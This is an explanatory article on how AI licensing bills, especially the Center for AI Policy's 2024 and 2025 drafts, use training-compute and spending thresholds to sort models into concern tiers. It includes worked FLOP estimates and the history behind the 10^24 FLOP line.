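# Compute thresholds for concern tiers in AI licensing bills drafted by safety advocates

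## Training compute and why draft laws count it

Since 2023, several organisations worried about advanced AI have drafted laws and treaties to control it. Some of the draft laws sort AI systems into concern tiers, groups that the drafters judge about equally risky, and would require developers to get a government permit before training or releasing the riskier systems. Officials need something they can measure to place a system in a tier. One common choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a legal duty or a higher tier begins.

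The best-known tiered draft came from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that launched in 2023 to turn ideas about catastrophic AI risk into legislative text and that had shut down by September 2025 for lack of money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for AI safety rules around the world and backed California's Senate Bill 1047, as SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* reported in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, has proposed an international agreement on AI, which Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list among the lasting regimes that a one-year slowdown could make time for. (Larsen ran CAIP when it launched.)

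A model bill is a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its main one, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers, and CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. A year later CAIP (2025) released a successor that would require independent auditors to vouch for the safeguards of the largest systems' developers before a federal office issued a deployment permit. CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, but a former employee wrote of CAIP's impact in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that "we don't really know".

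### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a model consists almost entirely of such steps. The computer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs performed during training.

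FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speedometer reading. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a developer would need some 5,300 of these chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

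People often confuse total operations with operations per second. SecurityWeek reported that American rules applied to models trained on 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would require more than 300 billion A100s. The mistake is understandable because some rules do concern speed. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 included a threshold for the total operations used in training and, as Heim and Koessler note, a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

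The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes the gaps between them easy to underestimate. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. So 10^26 (also written 1e26) is a hundred times 10^24, and a model at 5 × 10^24 is only halfway to 10^25. Even so, an order of magnitude has not been much of a buffer, because by Heim and Koessler's figures the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, or tenfold in roughly twenty months.

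### Estimating the total

For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. If the developer trains the model on the same text several times, every pass counts towards D.

The factor of six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four. The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, but that share is usually small for models of this kind.

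GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 3.14 × 10^23, a little under a third of 10^24.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) calculates the training compute for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high and enough to put the model over one or two legal thresholds.

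The other method estimates compute from the hardware used. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours of A100 time. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, this gives about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission lets developers use either method so long as they believe the answer is accurate to within 30%. When thresholds lie a factor of ten apart, an error of that size matters only for models already close to one.

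Deciding which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually added about 1% in 2024, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be a nuisance. For its most demanding tier of models, the European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one.

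The broader view looks better now than it did in 2024, because developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. For this stage, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per active parameter to generate each token of an attempt and six to learn from it, plus two more if the method compares the model with a reference copy. Heim's recommendation has also changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, advises the EU to count by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. If a bill says only "operations used in training", developers can dispute whether each of these items counts.

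### From compute to capability

Legislators have reason to count training compute because it correlates with what models can do. Researchers best understand its link to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law. When developers choose model size and data well, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such laws are local fits to data and that their slopes differ between settings, so these exact percentages should not be applied to today's models.

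Small falls in loss tend to bring larger and less even gains in ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, where the smaller models scored close to zero and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A drafter can expect a model with a hundred times the compute to be more capable overall, but cannot tell which abilities will appear or when. The scaling laws also describe pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can cope with misuse. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk",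 and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Drafters use training compute anyway, mostly because developers can estimate it before training starts. The chips are expensive, so developers plan large runs carefully. A law can then require, for example, protection against theft of the model while it is still being trained. A test of dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

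Compute is also hard to hide or fake. A developer might tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Large runs need thousands of chips, often in someone else's data centre, and the owner can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. This works better for runs that a developer has declared. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large clusters and relying on whistleblowers.

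Cost also rises with compute, which helps drafters keep small companies and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million and of a 10^25 run at about $7 million, based on a 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour for a newer Nvidia chip and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told reporters that compute was "sort of the best thing we have" for spotting broadly dangerous systems.

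Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should treat a compute threshold as an initial filter. When a model crosses it, the government should be alerted and the developer should have to evaluate the model. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with US environmental regulation, where contaminant concentrations above a set level lead to a fuller risk assessment. A few precautions can apply from the start, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute can pick out models for scrutiny but should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

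The EU's rules follow this pattern fairly closely. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue in that notification that the model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

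Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. Having to wait for the government's permission is a heavy duty, so permits fit this principle less well than lighter requirements do. A licensing bill can still follow the principle if compute determines only who has to apply, and an examination of the system and its safeguards determines who gets a permit. If the operation count also largely determined who gets one, the bill would be using it for a purpose that even its defenders think it serves badly.

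Tiers are one way to ease the problem. Most laws with a compute threshold apply their main duties above a single line, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives as 10^25 FLOP for the EU and 10^26 for California and New York. A small difference in compute can therefore decide whether a developer has few duties under that law or all of them. The EU is a partial exception, since it also has a lower mark at 10^23 that helps to identify general-purpose models, with lighter duties. A tiered bill adds duties at each of several lines, so drafters can ask a little of many developers and require permits only from the few whose systems worry them most. CAIP's 2024 draft has four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, so its drafters need to justify three boundaries.

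## The cut-offs in the Center for AI Policy's drafts

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put its 2024 bill online about a month before publicising it. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, links the bill to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. CAIP's announcement, *Release* (2024), followed on 9 April and lists "risk classification levels" among the terms the bill defines, but gives no numbers. The numbers appear in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He quotes the definitions of three of the four tiers and paraphrases most of the rest of the bill, so the wording of those definitions is fairly reliable, but the detail of the duties depends largely on his interpretation.

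### Four tiers and one FLOP figure

The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to oversee AI systems in four tiers. Each tier's definition starts with how dangerous a system might be. A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring at least one such capability. It might substantially speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents if it turned out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected, or somewhat harder to control. A high-concern system either has a capability that could pose major security risks or is at or very near the frontier of AI development, where the drafters considered the threats "not yet fully understood".

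For the two lower tiers, the drafters added an initial compute threshold, which the agency could change later. A system is low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. It is medium-concern if the run used at least that much and the system does not meet the criteria for a higher tier.

The definition of high concern, as Zvi quotes it, has no FLOP figure. The only numerical trigger he reports is that a medium-concern system becomes high-concern when it reaches 80% on any one of a list of benchmarks. He cites that list as clause 3(v)(3)(a)(ii) of the bill, which implies a clause (i), so the bill probably had at least one other concrete trigger. That trigger may well have been an amount of compute, but his review does not give it.

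Under the frontier part of the definition, a model can enter the high tier with no known dangerous ability, simply because it is among the best models of its time. On a literal reading, it could also leave the tier once its rivals were well ahead. The 10^24 threshold, by contrast, stays fixed until the agency changes it, and more developers cross it each year as computation gets cheaper.

The drafters gave neither a number nor a definition for the extremely high tier. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to write the definition and 30 months to write the rules for deployment.

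| Tier | Initial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, unless the system meets a higher tier's criteria | Register the training plan, test monthly, stop and report at 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or near the frontier; 80% on any listed benchmark | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
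| Extremely high concern | None yet: the agency has 12 months to write a definition | None yet: the agency has 30 months to write deployment rules |

The definition of medium-concern has an exception for systems that belong in a higher tier, but the definition of low-concern, as quoted, has none. If an efficient developer trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and it scored 85% on a listed benchmark, one clause would make it low-concern and another would apparently make it high-concern. In practice the low-concern clause would probably win, because only medium-concern developers have to run the benchmark tests, so other developers would not have to find out their models' scores.

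CAIP's phrase "final training run" also seems to leave out versions that a developer trains and then abandons, and any "teacher" model whose outputs it uses for training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that regulators should count both, along with everything else a developer spends on a project. A developer might also divide the training. If it trained a base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and later trained the same model further with 5 × 10^23, the total would be 1.4 × 10^24, but neither run would reach the cut-off. An agency could close this gap by rule if it noticed the gap before developers did.

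### What each tier would bring

The developer of a low-concern system would not have to do anything. The developer of a medium-concern system would register a training plan in advance. The plan would state who was training the model, the most compute they would use, the system's purpose, where the training would take place (including any cloud service) and the system's final scores on benchmarks the agency selected. Zvi found it odd to ask for scores before training starts. The drafters most likely wanted a forecast, since elsewhere the bill gives permit applicants credit for showing that they can predict capabilities.

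Once training began, the developer would test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. Zvi mentions no further duty for models below that score, and the developer could apparently release them without approval. The 10^24 threshold would therefore trigger only registration and testing, much as Heim and Koessler recommend for a compute threshold, and the developer would need a permit only once there was some evidence of what the system could do.

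CAIP's drafters also proposed that anyone who intentionally sabotaged a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny would be guilty of a misdemeanour, with a penalty of six months to a year. Zvi thought it should be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application.

A high-concern system would need four separate permits:

- The hardware permit covers one particular collection of machines. A developer that substantially adds to it or changes it must apply again.
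- The training permit covers one system. Adding features that were not in the application requires a new permit.
- The permit for model weights, the parameters that a model has learned, covers possession of one set of weights.
- The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users.

Companies often change their models and customers, so a busy developer might file many applications a year. Zvi accepted the logic of separate permits but doubted that a government office would both approve trivial changes quickly and scrutinize serious ones. Existing systems would benefit from a grandfather clause.

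Panels of three randomly selected human "AI judges" would decide on each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The criteria they would score for a training permit include the highest capabilities the developer intends, its reasons for thinking them safe, its compute budget and schedule, its plan for halting if the model's abilities depart from the forecast, and protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the panel would consider evidence that the system is robustly aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend), plans to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could replicate itself or help someone make a bioweapon. The agency could also require outside audits, insurance or limits on compute. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, and the bill's felonies carry 10 to 25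 years in prison.

Compute plays only a small part in this decision. The developer has to state a budget, and the panel judges almost everything else. This addresses the concern that an operation count is too crude to decide who gets a permit, but it gives officials a lot of discretion. The scores would depend partly on an applicant's resources and reputation, and Zvi concluded that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He supported most of the bill's aims but wanted more of the criteria to be hard requirements, and a company about to spend heavily on training would probably want that too.

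Specialised systems would get a fast track, a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines, weather forecasting and image generators. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks the bill for governing systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". The bill does cover that range, but the article omits that weather forecasting systems would qualify for the short form. Zvi had the opposite objection. He thought the fast track should depend on what a system can do, not on what its developer plans to use it for. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, gave the example of a model that forecasts supply and demand. To do that really well, it might have to learn to predict much of what happens in the world.

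The high tier's rules are poorly suited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that they could not withdraw a dangerous model later, and it ruled out automatic decisions. Zvi counted five of the eight deployment criteria that an open-weight model could not satisfy. For instance, its developer cannot trace, monitor or shut down the copies, and users can train the safeguards away. If he is right, crossing into the high tier would have amounted to a ban on releasing the weights, despite the bill's language on fair consideration.

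The bill lists matters that the agency should consider when it writes rules for the extremely high tier, including whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Zvi thought that no system powerful enough for this tier could meet such conditions with existing methods. On his view, the tier is a ban, and the drafters left someone else to choose where it starts. He complained that the bill did not define the tier, and added that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks had similar gaps at the time.

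### Classifying an imaginary model

Take a developer that plans a language model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 5 trillion tokens of training text. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND gives its training compute:

6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times the low-concern limit. If the developer had stopped at 1.6 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^23 and the bill would have imposed no requirements on it.

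The next step is to check whether anything puts the model in a higher tier. Suppose rivals already have clearly stronger models and nobody expects this one to have a dangerous capability. The model is then medium-concern, and the developer registers its plan with a maximum of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training will take about 120 days on 2,300 A100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

After 30 days the model's best score on a listed benchmark is 58%, and after 60 days it is 74%, and training continues. After 90 days and about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, the model scores 81% on one benchmark and much lower on the others. That one score is enough to make it a high-concern system, so the developer stops training and reports the result. To finish the run, the developer needs a training permit and a hardware permit for the cluster, and it needs another permit to keep the weights. If the agency grants them,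 the developer resumes training, and it must apply again before it releases the model to users.

The same developer could have released the same kind of model without a permit if its best score at the end had been 79%. The amount of compute made the model subject to testing, but a difference of two percentage points on one test determined almost everything after that.

With ten times as many chips, the run would take 12 days and end before the first monthly test. Unless the agency also required a test at the end, a developer rich enough to own a cluster that large could finish training a high-concern model before having to test it. Requiring a test after every set amount of compute would have made testing harder to avoid by training faster.

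### The billion-dollar line of 2025

The Responsible AI Act of 2025, which CAIP released on 29 April of that year, sets a very different boundary by covering only the largest general-purpose systems. It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. Its definition of a frontier model reportedly also uses 10^26 FLOP in some cases. CAIP's summary does not mention concern tiers.

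The duties changed as well. The 2024 bill would have required permits for hardware, training and possession of model weights. The 2025 announcement mentions only the deployment permit and its independent audit. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, said in May 2025 that outside evaluators had little bargaining power while testing was voluntary, and that companies often gave them a preview version and little time. If the government could block a release over a poor audit, he argued, companies would have to take the auditors' concerns seriously.

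Hardware rules would apply separately from the audits. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report any quarter in which they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips.

CAIP's wording applies the $1 billion spending threshold to the developer and the 10^26 FLOP threshold to the model. If a model must meet both conditions to be covered, the bill covers every model above 10^26 FLOP from a company that spends $1.2 billion on a dozen training runs. It exempts a company that spends $500 million on a single model and trains nothing else, even if that model is several times larger than any of the first company's.

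Alternatively, the $1 billion could apply to each model. Green-Lowe wrote of audits for "billion-dollar AI models", which suggests that he sometimes thought of it this way. But then the 10^26 figure would be nearly redundant, because a training run that costs $1 billion would normally be far above it. The developer reading is more likely, because it makes both thresholds matter and the bill also uses the term "high-compute AI developer". However, it leaves open the period over which spending counts. A company that spends $300 million a year on training would pass $1 billion in its fourth year if spending accumulates, but never if each year is counted separately.

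On either reading, adding a spending exemption to a compute threshold lets developers avoid duties by staying under one limit or the other. Casper and colleagues recommend the opposite, that cost and compute each trigger duties independently, because developers can reduce one without reducing the other. Machine-generated text takes a lot of computation but is cheaper than text people are paid to write, which takes none. A developer could therefore stay under a spending limit by relying on machine-generated data and still carry out an enormous number of operations. With independent triggers, it would have to stay under both limits to avoid duties.

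A cut-off set in money does have advantages. A developer that buys services from another AI company may not know how much compute went into them, but Casper and colleagues point out that it knows what it paid and that an auditor can check the amount. Money also suits a bill that acts mainly at deployment, because by then the developer has done most of its spending and there are accounts to inspect.

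### From dollars to FLOP

To compare the two drafts, the $1 billion has to become an amount of compute. Other laws offer an exchange rate. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025, as combining its compute line, which was 10^26 FLOP, with at least $100 million in spending on compute. California's SB 1047 had used the same pair of numbers. Dividing one by the other gives a price:

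$100 million ÷ 10^26 FLOP = $1 per 10^18 FLOP

At that price, $1 billion buys 10^27 FLOP.

Legislators tend to choose round numbers, so the price implied by a pair of thresholds may differ from the market price and needs checking. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP equals $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP, at which $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At $1.80 per chip-hour, their estimate implies that each chip sustains roughly 700 trillion FLOP/s. If each chip sustained only 400 trillion, the price would rise to $1.25 per 10^18 FLOP and $1 billion would buy 8 × 10^26. Both totals are close enough to 10^27 for a comparison between powers of ten.

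These figures cover only the cost of renting chips for one run. If the $1 billion also includes data, failed experiments or salaries, less of it goes into the final run and the equivalent in FLOP is lower. If the price of computation halved, the same $1 billion would correspond to 2 × 10^27 FLOP without any amendment to the bill. A threshold fixed in FLOP would instead cost half as much to reach.

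The lowest threshold in CAIP's drafts rose about a thousandfold in a year, from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^27. This comparison slightly overstates how much the 2025 bill loosened the rules, because the two thresholds trigger different duties. In the 2024 bill, crossing 10^24 FLOP triggered registration and monthly tests, and only the high tier required permits. Still, the imaginary model above would cost about $3 million at $1 per 10^18 FLOP, and its developer could train 300 like it and remain exempt under the 2025 bill, even if all of them scored above 80%.

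Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in June 2025, and counted five to ten American firms that made them. A $1 billion cut-off falls inside that range, so it would cover the biggest spenders but could miss a firm whose frontier model cost $400 million, if that was most of its training budget. New York's $100 million cut-off would have covered both kinds of firm.

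The exemption looks weakest when developers get good results cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues call that figure misleadingly low because it leaves out the teacher model, R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. They do not estimate the full cost, but even at a hundred times the reported figure it would be less than $600 million, and an American developer with the same finances and no other large projects would be exempt.

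CAIP's announcement gives no reason for choosing $1 billion. Green-Lowe said the rewrite as a whole was meant to be "more Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for a bureaucracy. He also argued for a narrow scope because most AI models do not significantly increase the dangers CAIP cared about most, which were bioweapons, runaway self-improvement by AI, and people's gradual loss of control over their future. That argument supports a high cut-off, but it would support $300 million or $3 billion about as well.

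Experience in Congress had probably also influenced CAIP's view of scope. The 2024 bill had no congressional sponsor when Reason attacked it, and Green-Lowe wrote that staffers responded to talk of a ban or pause with blank stares but were willing to discuss mandatory audits. He described CAIP's policies as already the strongest that staffers would consider. CAIP nevertheless presented the 2025 bill as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity.

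## Why the medium-concern line was drawn at 10^24

CAIP's web page presenting its 2024 bill doesn't explain why the medium-concern line is at 10^24 FLOP, though it offers meetings to explain the bill's reasoning. The closest thing to a published explanation is a set of replies that Thomas Larsen, then CAIP's director, wrote on the online forum LessWrong in August 2023, about half a year earlier. He was defending an earlier set of cut-offs against critics, and his replies show what he wanted from a threshold and which objections he accepted.

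### The 2023 definition of frontier AI

CAIP's proposal at the time, as Larsen described it in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023), was a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and have the power to shut down frontier development in an emergency. There were no tiers yet. A model either counted as "frontier AI" and came under the licensing authority, or it did not. Meeting any one of several criteria was enough:

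- a parameter count, which Larsen gave in the discussion as 70 billion (a critic wrote of 80 billion)
- 1 trillion training tokens
- a training cost, for which one commenter thought $10 million a reasonable figure
- a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge that developers widely used to compare language models

When any one criterion is enough, the easiest one to meet determines how many models the law covers. Here that was the token count. Take a small model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

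6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 4% of 10^24, yet the model would have counted as frontier AI. Developers often train small models for this long because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run. Critics named seven families of open models that had been trained on at least a trillion tokens, including Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and Meta's Llama. One critic told Larsen that his definition would affect nearly every language model from the previous six months. Among the Llama models, only the two smallest from the first generation fell outside the definition.

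This was awkward for CAIP, which had been saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Larsen replied that he had made the data criterion strict because better algorithms would get more out of the same amount of data, but he then dropped the criterion. He also changed CAIP's wording to state that only a few labs "and people working with their models" would be regulated.

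The critics thought this still obscured how many people the definition would affect. The most popular version of Llama 2 had more than 500,000 downloads, and a search for its name on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, returned 3,276 results. Larsen responded that most AI development involves small systems such as image classifiers and weather forecasting. Both sides had a point, because they were counting different things. The definition would have left most AI projects alone but covered a large share of the people who worked with language models, who were the forum's readers.

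The parameter criterion counted every parameter of a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, so academic models with little ability could qualify as frontier AI. Larsen said he would look for a way to exclude them but was not sure doing so was worth the complexity.

A FLOP threshold deals with both problems. The FLOP count is based on active parameters multiplied by tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text stays well below the line, and a sparse model counts only for the parameters it uses. The threshold is also looser than the two criteria it could replace. A model that just met both, with 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than half of 10^24.

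Some commenters wanted to replace the whole list. One would have kept only the training cost and lowered the limit every year. At the 2024 prices used above, $10 million buys roughly 10^25 FLOP, ten times the line that CAIP later chose. Another would have covered any organisation with more than $100 million to spend on compute for AI research, which he thought would be a simple way to capture all the big labs. Another proposal was to compare each model with the best of its day. CAIP's later bills contain versions of the last two ideas, in the 2025 spending exemption and the frontier clause of the 2024 high tier, though nothing shows that the drafters got them from this discussion.

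### Just above Llama 2

One critic asked why the licensing threshold was 70% on MMLU. Larsen answered that the law needed a concrete definition, and that he did not mean it to mark the exact point at which models become catastrophic. Probably no existing model was capable of causing a catastrophe. He wanted the definition to give the authority legal power over any model that might be capable of one, and it would have to include some harmless models because nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly before training.

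That argument supports a low line but doesn't determine how low. Larsen based his lower limit on Llama 2, which he considered the best open model available and which scored 68.9%. Anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2 instead, so regulating weaker models seemed relatively unimportant to him. Models above that level might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous", so he set the bar just above Llama 2's score.

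Larsen also worried that if governments ever agreed to halt AI progress worldwide, someone could still try to reach human-level AI by building on the strongest open model. He therefore wanted the government to be able to stop the next open model from being better than the last. He did not want to recall models that people had already downloaded, which he agreed was impossible, and he promised to exempt them.

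Larsen was explaining a test score, not an amount of compute. But Llama 2's training compute is easy to estimate. Meta trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The 10^24 FLOP line is also just above Llama 2's training compute, by about 19%. The drafters may have taken the old rule and restated it in FLOP, but the evidence for this is circumstantial, and no statement by Larsen or CAIP confirms it.

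The new line resolves the most prominent complaint from 2023, which concerned the effect on the thousands of people who were adapting Llama 2. Bringing the 70-billion-parameter model up to 10^24 would take training on about another 380 billion tokens, whereas fine-tuning typically added about 1% to a model's compute. Ordinary adaptations would therefore be low-concern even if the agency added the original training to the total.

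The line's position just above Llama 2 may be a coincidence, because 10^24 is a round number. If drafters choose among powers of ten, 10^24 is the next one above any model between 10^23 and 10^24, and Llama 2 was near the top of that range. The timing also counts against a deliberate match. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen-72B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon-180B, both open models from 2023. Larsen had said that CAIP could raise the bar as better open models appeared. If the drafters had still been following his rule in the spring of 2024, and had measured it in compute, they should have put the line above Falcon, and the next power of ten is 10^25. By then Jason Green-Lowe had also replaced Larsen as executive director.

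A looser version of the inference is easier to believe. Larsen wanted a line above the best open model and well below anything catastrophic. GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, used an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The only powers of ten between Llama 2 and GPT-4 are 10^24 and 10^25, and a drafter who wanted an inclusive definition would choose the lower one. Nobody at CAIP would have needed to work out Llama 2's compute to arrive at 10^24.

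### A number already in circulation

The drafters may also have borrowed the figure. *Taking control*, a policy paper published in October 2023, recommended 10^24 FLOP as the initial level above which an international body would prohibit all AI development. MIRI later used the same number for the same purpose. The paper gives two reasons: advanced hardware has greatly affected AI performance, and the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. The first reason supports limiting compute but not any particular limit. The second resembles Larsen's remark about image classifiers and explains why a drafter might not go below 10^24. It doesn't explain why the drafter wouldn't choose a higher threshold such as 10^25, which would affect even fewer developers.

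Gladstone's *AI Action Plan* (2024), to which CAIP linked its bill, may also have influenced the threshold. Its reasoning is based on "breakout" time, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system that matches the current best. Its example rules aim for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

This method produces a limit on a cluster's speed rather than a threshold on total compute. If GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, an actor who needs 18 months to match it can sustain about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Better algorithms would shorten the time, so the worst-case limit would be lower still. At 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a developer would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 25 days, but the method gives no reason to set a threshold at that point. Gladstone expected regulators to choose and update their own thresholds, though some readers took the numbers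 in its example for proposals.

In his review of the bill, Zvi remarked that the medium-concern threshold of 10^24 "shows up in such drafts". By 2024, then, the number was something of a convention among people drafting strict AI rules. Both this convention and Larsen's reasoning probably influenced the choice.

### Too low now, or too high later

Most critics in 2023 objected that CAIP's definition covered plainly harmless models. One wrote that a score of 70% on MMLU was about the level of ChatGPT 3.5, which was very far from being able to cause a catastrophe. Larsen did not dispute this, but replied that the threshold was where the government gained the ability to say no, and that he had deliberately set it well before catastrophe.

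That reply is hard to defend in a legislature, because supporters of a threshold set well below the dangerous level can't point to a dangerous model near it. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* predicted that chip companies would fight compute limits by asking how anyone knew that a given number of FLOP was dangerous, and by demanding to see a model that was too dangerous to control.

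Other commenters thought that a low line was unavoidable. One asked readers to suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms since GPT-4. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, they will be about a thousand times (2^10) as efficient after ten years, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what once took 10^27. A fixed line therefore has to start low to still be safe ten years later, when a great many developers will be above it. The commenter guessed that CAIP's proposal would affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years and said that CAIP should admit this.

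The commenter preferred a threshold that falls by half each year. On the same assumptions, such a threshold could start at 10^27 and would reach 10^24 only after a decade, burdening far fewer developers in the meantime. But legislators would have to write a forecast of algorithmic progress into the law, and if they guessed too low, the threshold would fall too slowly. CAIP's 2024 bill instead sets a fixed initial number that the agency can change. This avoids the forecast, but it does not justify starting at the level a falling threshold would reach ten years later.

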